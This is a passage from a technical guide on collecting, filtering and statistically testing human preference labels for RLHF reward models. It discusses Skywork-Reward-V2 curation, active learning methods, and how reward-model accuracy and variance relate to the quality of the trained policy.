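Labelling new pairs is therefore the better default. Relabelling makes more sense for test pairs, for specialist topics where good prompts are scarce, and for mistakes that the original annotators share. For example, if the original annotators don't check links, new pairs they label will contain the same error.

### When the policy changes

New pairs also keep the training data close to what the reward model has to judge. An early policy might write one sensible answer and one confused one, and a reward model can learn to tell them apart by fluency. After some reinforcement learning, both answers are fluent, and they may differ only in a single false claim. The old pairs contain few comparisons like that, even if their labels are accurate.

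Anthropic's 2022 paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the company's reward models were less reliable at high scores and attributes this to a shortage of training pairs with answers that good. To collect more of these pairs, Anthropic had crowd workers compare answers from its best policies. About once a week, it added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy.

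The final reward model was 74% accurate on test pairs from the initial models, 70% on pairs from models that used an early reward model to pick their best answers, and 67% on pairs from the weekly policies. Anthropic took the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart, though noisier labels could also explain it.

Anthropic also tested whether the benefit came only from having more data. It trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial models and another on the same number split evenly among the three sources, about 15,000 from each. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that newer pairs help even when the number of labels stays the same, although it doesn't show that updates have to be weekly.

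Collecting labels in rounds can also make the answer pairs less varied, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike. Anthropic partly offset this by collecting answers from several saved versions of the policy at once.

Meta also collected its comparisons for *Llama 2* in weekly batches, 14 in total. Annotators wrote the prompts and compared answers from two variants of the model. Meta set aside 1,000 pairs from each batch for testing, so its test set changed along with the policy. The share of pairs marked "negligibly better or unsure" grew over time, which could lower average accuracy even if the reward model was improving. Meta reported a steady rise in accuracy, but the data became both larger and newer each week, so the rise could have come from either change or both. Anthropic's comparison separated the two effects.

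Old data is still worth keeping. Meta trained its third policy only on answers from the second and found that the third was worse at writing rhymes. Adding back the best answers from earlier versions helped, though Meta gives no figures. A reward model trained only on the latest pairs could similarly get worse at telling apart answers like those in earlier pairs.

### Eight rounds at Skywork

*Human-AI Curation Synergy* (ICLR 2026), the paper on Skywork-Reward-V2, used rounds to decide which existing labels to trust. It gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, most with labels nobody had checked.

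The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Before labelling, a language model described each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed. It also wrote a guideline for judging each pair. Each round had four steps.

1. **Check some pairs by hand.** Annotators used the descriptions and a written protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. These pairs formed the "gold" set.

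2. **Train and test.** The developers trained a reward model on a "silver" set labelled by language models, then tested it on the gold set.

3. **Find similar pairs.** For each gold pair, they searched the unchecked pool for pairs with similar conversations and descriptions, and took more of them when the reward model had done badly on the gold pair.

4. **Label what they found.** Several language models judged the new pairs repeatedly and combined their verdicts. Their prompts included similar gold pairs as examples, so human decisions guided the AI labels. The results joined the silver set.

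If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct choice on a gold pair, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

For each gold pair that the model ranks wrongly, the search brings in eight others. It brings in four for a pair with a probability $p$ of 0.55, and one for a pair with 0.95. The search therefore concentrates on the model's weaknesses but still covers some of what it does well. It also starts from labels that people have checked, so a low $p$ is more likely to mean that the model is wrong than that the label is.

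The second stage applied the results to the tens of millions of remaining pairs without further human labelling. The developers kept a pair if their best reward model agreed with its recorded label and otherwise sent it to the language models. They also trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. A second filter kept labels that agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed that filter without needing new labels. In the end, 26 million pairs remained and 14 million went into a discard pool.

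### What the checking added

In a test with an early, 16-million-pair version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the reward model trained on the initial seed data. With curated pairs, scores kept rising as the dataset grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A reward model may therefore still be able to improve even when adding uncurated data doesn't help.

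The developers also compared three ways of using human annotators, starting from the same seed model.

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Descriptions and guidelines as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each method used a different subset of pairs. Before curation, reward models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from bare pairs could be due to the choice of subset. The 3.2-point gain is too large for that explanation. But annotators who search for facts or test code need more time per pair, so the methods weren't compared at equal annotation time. The developers ran the comparison only for the first round.

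AI labels added little without human guidance. In a related experiment, filtering with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and showing those models similar gold pairs added another 0.9 points.

Reversing the labels of the discarded pairs and adding the pairs back improved the reward model at every stage. In the final data, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 without the reversed pairs and 88.6 with them. Reversing may have helped because the discarded labels had failed checks by reward models and language models that relied on human-checked examples. Reversing labels is riskier when the only evidence against them is a stalled reward model.

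### Seeking the pairs that filters remove

Active learning chooses which pairs to label by how much the model is expected to learn from them. It often selects pairs with small absolute margins, which a confidence filter would delete. Either choice can make sense, because a margin near zero can mean that people are divided or that the reward model hasn't learned the distinction. Additional labels help much more in the second case.

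Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the case for close pairs. Their goal is to find the more popular answer in every pair with as few labels as possible. If $d$ is the estimated score difference and $u$ is the uncertainty around it, their simpler method asks about the pair with the highest value of

$$u - |d|.$$

Once the confidence interval has shrunk enough to exclude zero, the winner is clear enough, and the method uses its labels elsewhere.

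In one of their examples, 99 of 100 unrelated comparisons have a true score difference of 1, and the last has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, a method based only on uncertainty needs on the order of 10,000 labels, while theirs needs about 200. Their method stops collecting labels for the 99 easy pairs early, while the other keeps collecting them for all 100 to measure every difference equally precisely.

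The theory assumes that no pair is an exact tie and that the model can represent people's preferences correctly. On a true toss-up, the interval would keep including zero no matter how many people voted. The running example has 20,000 toss-ups, so a developer needs to limit the number of votes per pair.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that seeking large score differences works better. But their method chooses which two answers to compare, whereas Zhao and Jun start with the pairs already made. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers and a small ensemble of reward models estimated each answer's score and its uncertainty. The selection rule then picked two answers, and an AI judge labelled the pair. One of the researchers' own rules, DeltaUCB, picks the two answers whose difference could plausibly be largest. With $u$ as the combined uncertainty,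 its score is roughly

$$|d| + u.$$

The table compares both scores on four invented pairs with a filter that deletes absolute margins below 0.5.

| Pair | $\lvert d\rvert$ | $u$ | Zhao and Jun | DeltaUCB | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, of a familiar type | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 | Keeps |
| Apparently clear, unfamiliar | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Keeps |
| Close, familiar | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Deletes |
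| Close, unfamiliar | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Deletes |

Zhao and Jun's method would choose the close, unfamiliar pair, and DeltaUCB would choose the apparently clear one. Both methods score pairs higher for uncertainty, which the filter ignores. The filter therefore treats the two close pairs alike, although the model can learn much only from the unfamiliar one.

Melikidze and colleagues used the pairs from each rule to train a standard reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. The gains below are in percentage points over the base model, measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward models and on the average of four other benchmarks for the policies.

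| How the two answers are chosen | Reward model | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Largest plausible difference (DeltaUCB) | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Judge all 30, take the best and worst (MaxMin) | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| Always the same small and large model (DeltaQwen) | 10.0 | 13.7 |

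The researchers treat reward-model differences below 2 points as noise. By that standard, DeltaUCB clearly beat random selection and InfoMax didn't. Pairing two strong answers did worse than random selection. But a clear difference between the paired answers wasn't enough by itself to train a good reward model. DeltaQwen produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model, and the researchers attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety in the data. All of DeltaQwen's pairs compare the same two models, so a reward model may learn to recognise the larger one's style.

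Reward models also benefited less from selection than policies did. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of the best-selected pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones, but reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset. An AI judge supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how the rules would compare if the labels came from people, whose choices are less consistent.

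Random selection is a strong competitor in other settings too. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that an active method for DPO has trouble outperforming it when both get the same number of labels at each step. The active method narrows the candidates by uncertainty, then takes the pairs with the largest implicit margins.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

To use active selection on noisy data, a developer needs a score that is high when the model lacks knowledge and low when people are simply divided. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use information gain. Suppose several plausible reward models each predict the chance $q$ that a person will choose A. The information gain is

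$$H(\bar q) - \overline{H(q)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the bars are averages over the models. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the part that would remain even if the developer knew which model was right.

If every model predicts 50% for a pair, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero, because another vote wouldn't favour one model over another. If half the models predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50% and the first term is 1 bit. But each model is fairly confident, so the second term is 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits. A vote on this pair would help show which models are right. An absolute filter that uses the average prediction would delete both pairs.

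Zhou and Biyik tested their way of generating the plausible models on simulated control tasks, where it needed no more labels than four established alternatives and took less computing time. They didn't test it on reward models that score text. A developer can approximate information gain with several cross-fitted models, but models trained on the same mistakes will agree. If they have all learned to favour dead links, the estimated gain will be close to zero and the method won't select those pairs for checking. The developer therefore has to choose some pairs at random.

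*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that how much information a comparison provides depends on who labels it. For example, a medical pair on which the models disagree may be worth labeling only if a doctor does it.

### Labels made by models

Labels from a model cost so little that a developer may want people to label a few thousand pairs and a model to label the rest. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) used the reward model itself to label the rest. They trained it on 15% of a dataset's human labels, had it judge the remaining pairs, and retrained it on its most confident judgments.

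The reward model predicts the probability that an answer is good. At first, the method kept a pair if one answer scored above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Later it kept pairs whose probabilities differed by more than 0.3, even if both answers looked good or both looked bad. It stopped when too few pairs met either test. For HH-RLHF, about 600 pairs were enough to continue.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, close to the 70.5% from training on all the human labels. The average gain across 12 combinations of model and dataset was 7.9 points. But the starting models seem unusually weak. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 10–25% of HH-RLHF reached 95% of the accuracy from training on all of it. Here, that would be about 67%. Some of the gain may therefore come from further training rather than the new labels.

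The first loop added 4.5 points on average. The second loop added the least, and it lowered accuracy for a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. The researchers concluded that adding more easy pairs would help little, and they switched to the second test for the third loop.

Their proof that the method improves the model assumes that the model's confident labels are right more than half the time. Errors can reinforce themselves even when this is true. In the dead-links example, 60% of annotators chose the worse answer, so a reward model that fits their votes gives that answer a 60% chance of being preferred. If the developer accepts any prediction above 55% as a label, the label on every new pair of this kind will favour the answer with dead links. The next reward model is then trained on seemingly unanimous labels and becomes more confident in the mistake. The assumption could still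 hold because the labels on all other pairs could be right often enough.

Only outside evidence can break this loop. In September 2026, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, proposed having the model also label the pairs that people have labelled, so that its errors can be measured. In each batch, let $h$ be the average gradient from human labels on $n$ pairs, $m$ the average from the model's labels on the same pairs, and $M$ the average from its labels on many other pairs. Training uses

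$$\hat g = (1-a-b)\,m + a\,h + b\,M.$$

Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ uses only human labels, and $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ only the model's. Setting both to 1 gives $M + (h - m)$, the model's gradient corrected by its measured error. Any setting with $a = 1$ is unbiased, but it depends heavily on a few human labels and can therefore be very noisy. ABC-Align accepts some bias in return for less noise. If $B$ is the size of the model's bias and $S$ is the part of the variance in human gradients that its labels can't account for, the best weight with plentiful model labels is

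$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}.$$

If $B$ is 0.1 and $S$ is 1, $a^*$ is 0.09 with 10 human labels per batch and 0.91 with 1,000. A biased model can therefore be useful when human labels are scarce, but it should have less influence as they accumulate. Developers can't observe $B$ directly, so the method adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training.

Frankel and colleagues tested it by training the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter reward model. They kept 5% of a dataset's original labels to stand in for human ones and had other models label the rest. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs.

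| Source of the other labels | Agreement with original labels | Original labels only | Simple pooling | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Simple pooling made the reward model worse once agreement fell to 66%, so it is worth measuring agreement before pooling the labels. The evidence for ABC-Align is less convincing. In the last row, the added labels contain no information about preferences, yet accuracy rose by five points. Under the paper's theory, the method should then do about as well as an unbiased one, whose accuracy was 66%. The improvement must come from something else, such as chance or a side effect of the training procedure, which may also have raised accuracy in the other rows.

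In a separate test, a well-chosen fixed mixture reached about 69%, compared with 68% for the adaptive method. A developer can therefore start by trying a few fixed weights on human-labelled validation pairs.

### One round, step by step

The following plan spends 20,000 human labels. The exact split matters less than having a random group for comparison.

| Use | Labels |
|---|---|
| Test set: 1,000 random pairs, five votes each | 5,000 |
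| New training pairs chosen at random | 6,000 |
| New training pairs chosen actively | 6,000 |
| Second and third votes | 3,000 |

1. **Make new pairs.** Take recent prompts of the kind the policy will receive. Draw most answers from the current policy and the rest from earlier versions, and sometimes pair answers from different versions. If one version is clearly stronger, Cai and Li's method can also use these pairs to estimate how attentive each annotator is.

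2. **Set aside the random pairs first.** Choose the test pairs and the random training pairs before running any selection rule. A test set of actively chosen pairs would contain too many of the current model's weaknesses to show how it does overall.

3. **Choose the active pairs.** Score the remaining pairs with several cross-fitted reward models and pick those with the highest information gain. Limit the number per prompt, and include pairs similar to verified mistakes from the last round, as Skywork's developers did. Skip pairs on which all the models predict close to 50%.

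4. **Give annotators time and tools.** Require a fact search or a code test where it applies, and ask for a short reason. If that makes labels more expensive, collect fewer.

5. **Spend the extra votes carefully.** Get a second vote when a label strongly contradicts the reward models, and a third if the first two people disagree. Also get a second vote on a random tenth of the other training pairs. If only labels that contradict the models get checked, mistakes that people and models share will never come to light. Stop at five votes on any pair and record the split.

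6. **Add AI labels last.** Have the AI judge label the human-labelled pairs too, and compare its agreement rate on each type of prompt. Leave out the types on which it does badly, and give its labels less weight than human ones.

7. **Retrain on old and new data together.** Start from the original language model. Train a second reward model without this round's labels, and two more that each add only the random or only the active pairs. If the active pairs don't help more than the random ones, choose all of the next round's pairs at random.

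8. **Decide whether to stop.** Compare the models with and without the new labels on the test majorities. If they disagree on 10% of the 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about two points. Stop after two rounds in a row with a gain smaller than that, unless the two rounds together show a clear gain. Start again when the policy changes enough that accuracy on its new answers falls while annotators agree as often as before.

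## Testing whether the filtered reward model is better

After discarding pairs and retraining, a developer has to test whether the new reward model is better than the old one. Several common tests can make a filter look useful even when it hasn't improved the model.

### How a useless filter can look good

The easiest mistake is to filter the whole data set before splitting off the test pairs, which leaves fewer close calls in the test set. As calculated earlier, a perfect absolute filter raises the running example's accuracy ceiling from 80% to 87.5%. The same partly trained model that scored 74.6% on all the pairs would score 80.8% without the toss-ups.

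A signed filter distorts the test even more. If it deletes every test pair whose label the old reward model disagrees with, the old model's accuracy becomes 100%, and a better model can only match it or score lower. In the rice example, only the mistaken annotator's label would remain in the test set, so a new model that has learned to recognise the unsafe answer would be marked wrong.

Average confidence, meaning the average probability a model gives to the recorded choices, is also misleading. Lin and colleagues' filtered reward models gave those choices higher probabilities but didn't rank more pairs correctly, which can happen when scores just move further apart.

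Trying many cut-offs on the test set also favours the filter. Suppose a developer tries six cut-offs, none of which changes the model's true accuracy, and any two of the models pick different answers on 10% of 1,000 test pairs. The best of the six will beat the full-data model by about 0.9 percentage points on average, by luck. Choosing the cut-off on separate validation pairs and using the test set only once avoids this.

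A developer who wants to report all six comparisons can correct for making several comparisons with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five, and so on. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied this correction to published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't statistically significant (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points). Only overall scores were public, so the models couldn't be compared question by question, which might have shown that some of these gaps were significant.

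### How many test pairs a two-point gain needs

Both models should judge the same test pairs. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that only the new model gets right, $c$ the number that only the old one gets right, and $n$ the total. The gain is $(b-c)/n$. The formula for paired differences that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends then gives a standard error of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

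With 2,000 pairs, $b = 120$ and $c = 80$, the gain is 2.0 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4. If the developer ignored the pairing and compared two accuracies of around 75%, the interval would run from −0.7 to 4.7, and the same result would look inconclusive.

To plan a test, let $D$ be the share of pairs on which the models pick different answers and $\delta$ the gain to detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the developer needs

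$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{D}{\delta^2} \approx 7.85\,\frac{D}{\delta^2}.$$

| Test design | Pairs needed to detect a two-point gain |
|---|---|
| Same pairs, models differ on 5% | 980 |
| Same pairs, models differ on 10% | 1,960 |
| Same pairs, models differ on 20% | 3,920 |
| A separate test set for each model, accuracies of 74% and 76% | 7,350 each |

The earlier estimate of 960 pairs for a two-point gain used a less demanding standard. If the models differ on 10% of those pairs and the true gain is two points, the measured gain would exceed its margin of error only about half the time.

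These figures refer to the measured gain, which is smaller than the true gain because of label noise. If a true two-point gain comes entirely from leaning pairs, it measures as one point with single labels, and the developer needs 7,850 pairs instead of 1,960. With majorities of five votes, it would measure as 1.6 points and require about 3,100 pairs, but over 15,000 labels. When fresh pairs are cheap, it is therefore cheaper to compare two models using single labels on many pairs. Repeated votes are still needed to estimate the ceiling and identify which pairs are toss-ups.

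The formula also assumes that pairs are independent. Miller found that standard errors on one reading test tripled once the calculation accounted for questions that shared a passage. Preference pairs that share a prompt can cause the same problem, and offsetting a tripled standard error takes nine times as many pairs. Using one test pair per prompt avoids the problem.

### The test protocol

1. **Set the test pairs aside first.** Split by prompt before training any scoring model, and never filter the test set. For a two-point gain, a few thousand single-labelled pairs is a reasonable size.

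2. **Relabel a clean subset.** Take 1,000 of the test pairs at random, collect five votes on each, and have someone check facts and code on a sample. Choosing the subset by margin would filter the test set again.

3. **Train the controls.** For each filtered set, train a model on a random cut of the same size, and train one on all the pairs.

4. **Repeat with several seeds.** Test pairs can show that one particular model beats another, but the filter's next model might do worse. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of about 0.9 points with five seeds each and 1.4 with three. A larger test set doesn't reduce this. The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggest that their 0.1-point gain from filtering with language models alone may be within the randomness of training.

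5. **Fix the cut-off, then test.** Choose the cut-off on validation pairs, write down which comparison will decide the matter, and run the test set once.

### Gains and losses behind the average

The developer should break down accuracy by stated preference strength and by topic, because a filter can improve accuracy on clear pairs while reducing it on close ones. Each breakdown needs its own error bars. When Lin and colleagues kept a random 40% of HH-RLHF for their Llama-2 policy, the overall win rate changed little, from 80.1% to 80.5%, but helpfulness fell by 2.3 points and harmlessness rose by 3.1. Both changes could be chance, since helpfulness and harmlessness were each tested on only 256 prompts.

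An absolute filter also removes the training pairs that teach a reward model when two answers are equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test for this called Ties. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Average accuracy can hide poor results on Ties. An 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series averaged 78.2 on the benchmark but scored 72.9 on Ties, while the developers' earlier 27-billion-parameter model averaged 75.3 and scored 81.8 on Ties. The models differ in size and base model, so data curation may not be the cause of the lower Ties score.

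A calibration curve shows whether predicted probabilities match how often people choose each answer. Shen and colleagues point out that plotting only the probability of the chosen answer doesn't work, because every prediction above 50% then counts as right, so they enter each pair twice, once in each order. The developer groups the predictions into ten ranges and compares the average prediction in each with the share of cases where people chose the first answer. After a signed filter, the curve might show that people choose an answer 75% of the time when the model predicts 95%. If the overconfidence is uniform, dividing all the scores by a constant fixes it without changing any ranking.

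Good calibration isn't enough by itself, since a model that predicted 50% for every pair would have no calibration error on this curve. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that the best-calibrated reward models on RewardBench 2 also tended to be accurate, but that ranking models by calibration only partly matched ranking them by benchmark score.

A filter can also remove the views of a minority. Suppose 80% of annotators like short answers and 20% like thorough ones. A signed filter deletes many of the second group's labels because they contradict the model. Suppose that after retraining, accuracy rises from 74% to 77% on the first group's labels and falls from 63% to 55% on the second's. Average accuracy still rises, from 71.8% to 72.6%. One check is to compare the share of each group's labels that the filter deleted, which requires annotator records but no new labels. Another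 is to measure accuracy separately for each group. If the original and retrained models differ on 15% of pairs, about 180 test pairs from the smaller group are enough to detect a fall of eight points.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on the preferences of individual users. It reports that its scores correlate better than other benchmarks' scores with the quality of the resulting policies.

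### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy starts to write different answers, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* notes that good predictions on the fixed set don't guarantee good results on these new answers.

The size of the score differences matters as well as their order, because reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score is above the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the policy writes two answers equally often. If they score 1 and −1, the first is one point above average. If they score 0.1 and −0.1, the ranking is the same but the update is ten times smaller.

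Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, built a theory on this effect. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy writes to a prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3},$$

so dividing the variance by eight doubles this minimum time, however accurate the reward model is.

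They tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with little variance by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the models.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
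|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation depends heavily on including the squeezed model, which no developer would train by accident, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively. The comparison between models trained on different answers is more relevant in practice. The model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the trained models on UltraFeedback pairs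 but the least accurate on answers the policy wrote.

Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues found that a public reward model with high variance but low accuracy produced the largest rise in its own scores, without a matching rise in the true reward. Over longer training, inaccurate models are also more likely to reward answers that people don't want.

A filter that widens margins helps only if it widens the differences in score among the current policy's answers relative to the overall spread of scores. The experiments don't support the broader claim that any filter that widens margins helps, because Razin and colleagues first put all their reward models on a common scale. This cancels changes such as tripling every score, which multiplies the variance by nine. An absolute filter could even narrow the relative differences, because it removes many of the training pairs with similar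 answers, and the policy's answers to a prompt tend to resemble each other. To check, a developer can sample 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, put both reward models on a common scale and compare the variance within prompts.

### Benchmark scores and the resulting policies

The evidence that accuracy predicts results is much stronger for best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The models' average performance across the tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Best-of-n selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

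Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy started at an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same preference data raised that to 60.3. Weak reward models gave worse results with PPO, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO one. A two-point gain in accuracy within that range might therefore make no visible difference to the trained policy.

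Some reward models with high scores did badly in PPO. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from models with different further training, such as a Llama Instruct reward model and a Tulu policy, even though both came from the same Llama base model. It also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the PPO prompts. A developer can avoid the first problem by starting every reward model from the same line of models as the policy. The second could still arise if a filter removes most of the pairs on some topics, which is another reason to filter each type of prompt separately.

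Earlier work found benchmark scores unreliable. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse policies.

Results were no more encouraging in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Correlations between reward-model accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

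Their explanation is that some ranking errors do no harm. If the reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one, but both score below the policy's average, training makes both less likely. An error can even help, because a low score for a mediocre but common answer stops the policy from settling on it. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed a version of accuracy that doesn't count an error when the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better, but the correlations were still weak.

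Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared generative reward models, which write out reasons before choosing an answer. Two of these models scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with the first kept improving while a policy trained with the second collapsed. On HelpSteer3 pairs where the models chose correctly, an AI judge found that the reasons missed the real difference between the answers 40% of the time for the first model and 59% for the second. Across all the models tested, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy quality. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a choice counted as correct only if the reasons were also sound. However, the researchers tested few models and had trained some of them to give reasons that score well on the stricter measure.

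An ordinary reward model outputs a score without an explanation, but a developer can test it on pairs where style favours the worse answer. On RM-Bench, Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer in 88.9% of the easy pairs, where style favours that answer, and in 42.1% of the hard pairs, where style favours the wrong one. A filter that keeps pairs with a large reward margin could strengthen a model's reliance on style without lowering its average accuracy.

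### Choosing between two filters

In a hypothetical example, a developer compares a signed cut of 5% with an absolute cut of 20%. The control for each is a random cut of the same size, and the developer trains every reward model with five seeds. The main test uses 2,000 pairs, and a second test uses 1,000 pairs of answers from the current policy. In each comparison, the filtered model and its control pick different answers on 12% of the pairs. This disagreement and the variation between seeds give margins of error of about 1.8 points on the main test and 2.3 on the second.

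The developer then puts the reward models' scores on a common scale, because a wider spread would have the same effect as a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model. Next, the developer trains three policies with each filter's reward model. People compare these policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts with answers from policies trained using the full-data reward model. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

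| Measure | Signed cut, 5% | Absolute cut, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain over a random cut | +1.2 ± 1.8 | +2.6 ± 1.8 |
| The same, on the current policy's answers | +1.0 ± 2.3 | −3.0 ± 2.3 |
| Reward variance, compared with the full-data model | 105% | 60% |
| Policy win rate | 54.5% ± 3.1 | 46.0% ± 3.1 |

On the main test, only the absolute cut has a gain larger than its margin of error, so a developer who ran only this test would choose it. But the policy comparison reverses the ranking. The second and third rows suggest this is because the absolute cut removed the close pairs, which made the reward model better at telling good answers from poor ones but worse at separating the answers the policy now writes.

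The developer should choose the signed cut if all three of its policies beat the full-data ones, even though its accuracy gain could be zero. If some win and others lose, keeping all the pairs is safer, because the win rate's margin of error accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for random variation between training runs.

Training six extra policies takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to run best-of-16 selection first. That requires only sampling, scoring and some human comparisons, and it would probably have revealed the absolute cut's weakness on the policy's own answers. It wouldn't show how quickly a policy learns from either reward model, because a narrow spread of scores doesn't affect which answer scores highest.
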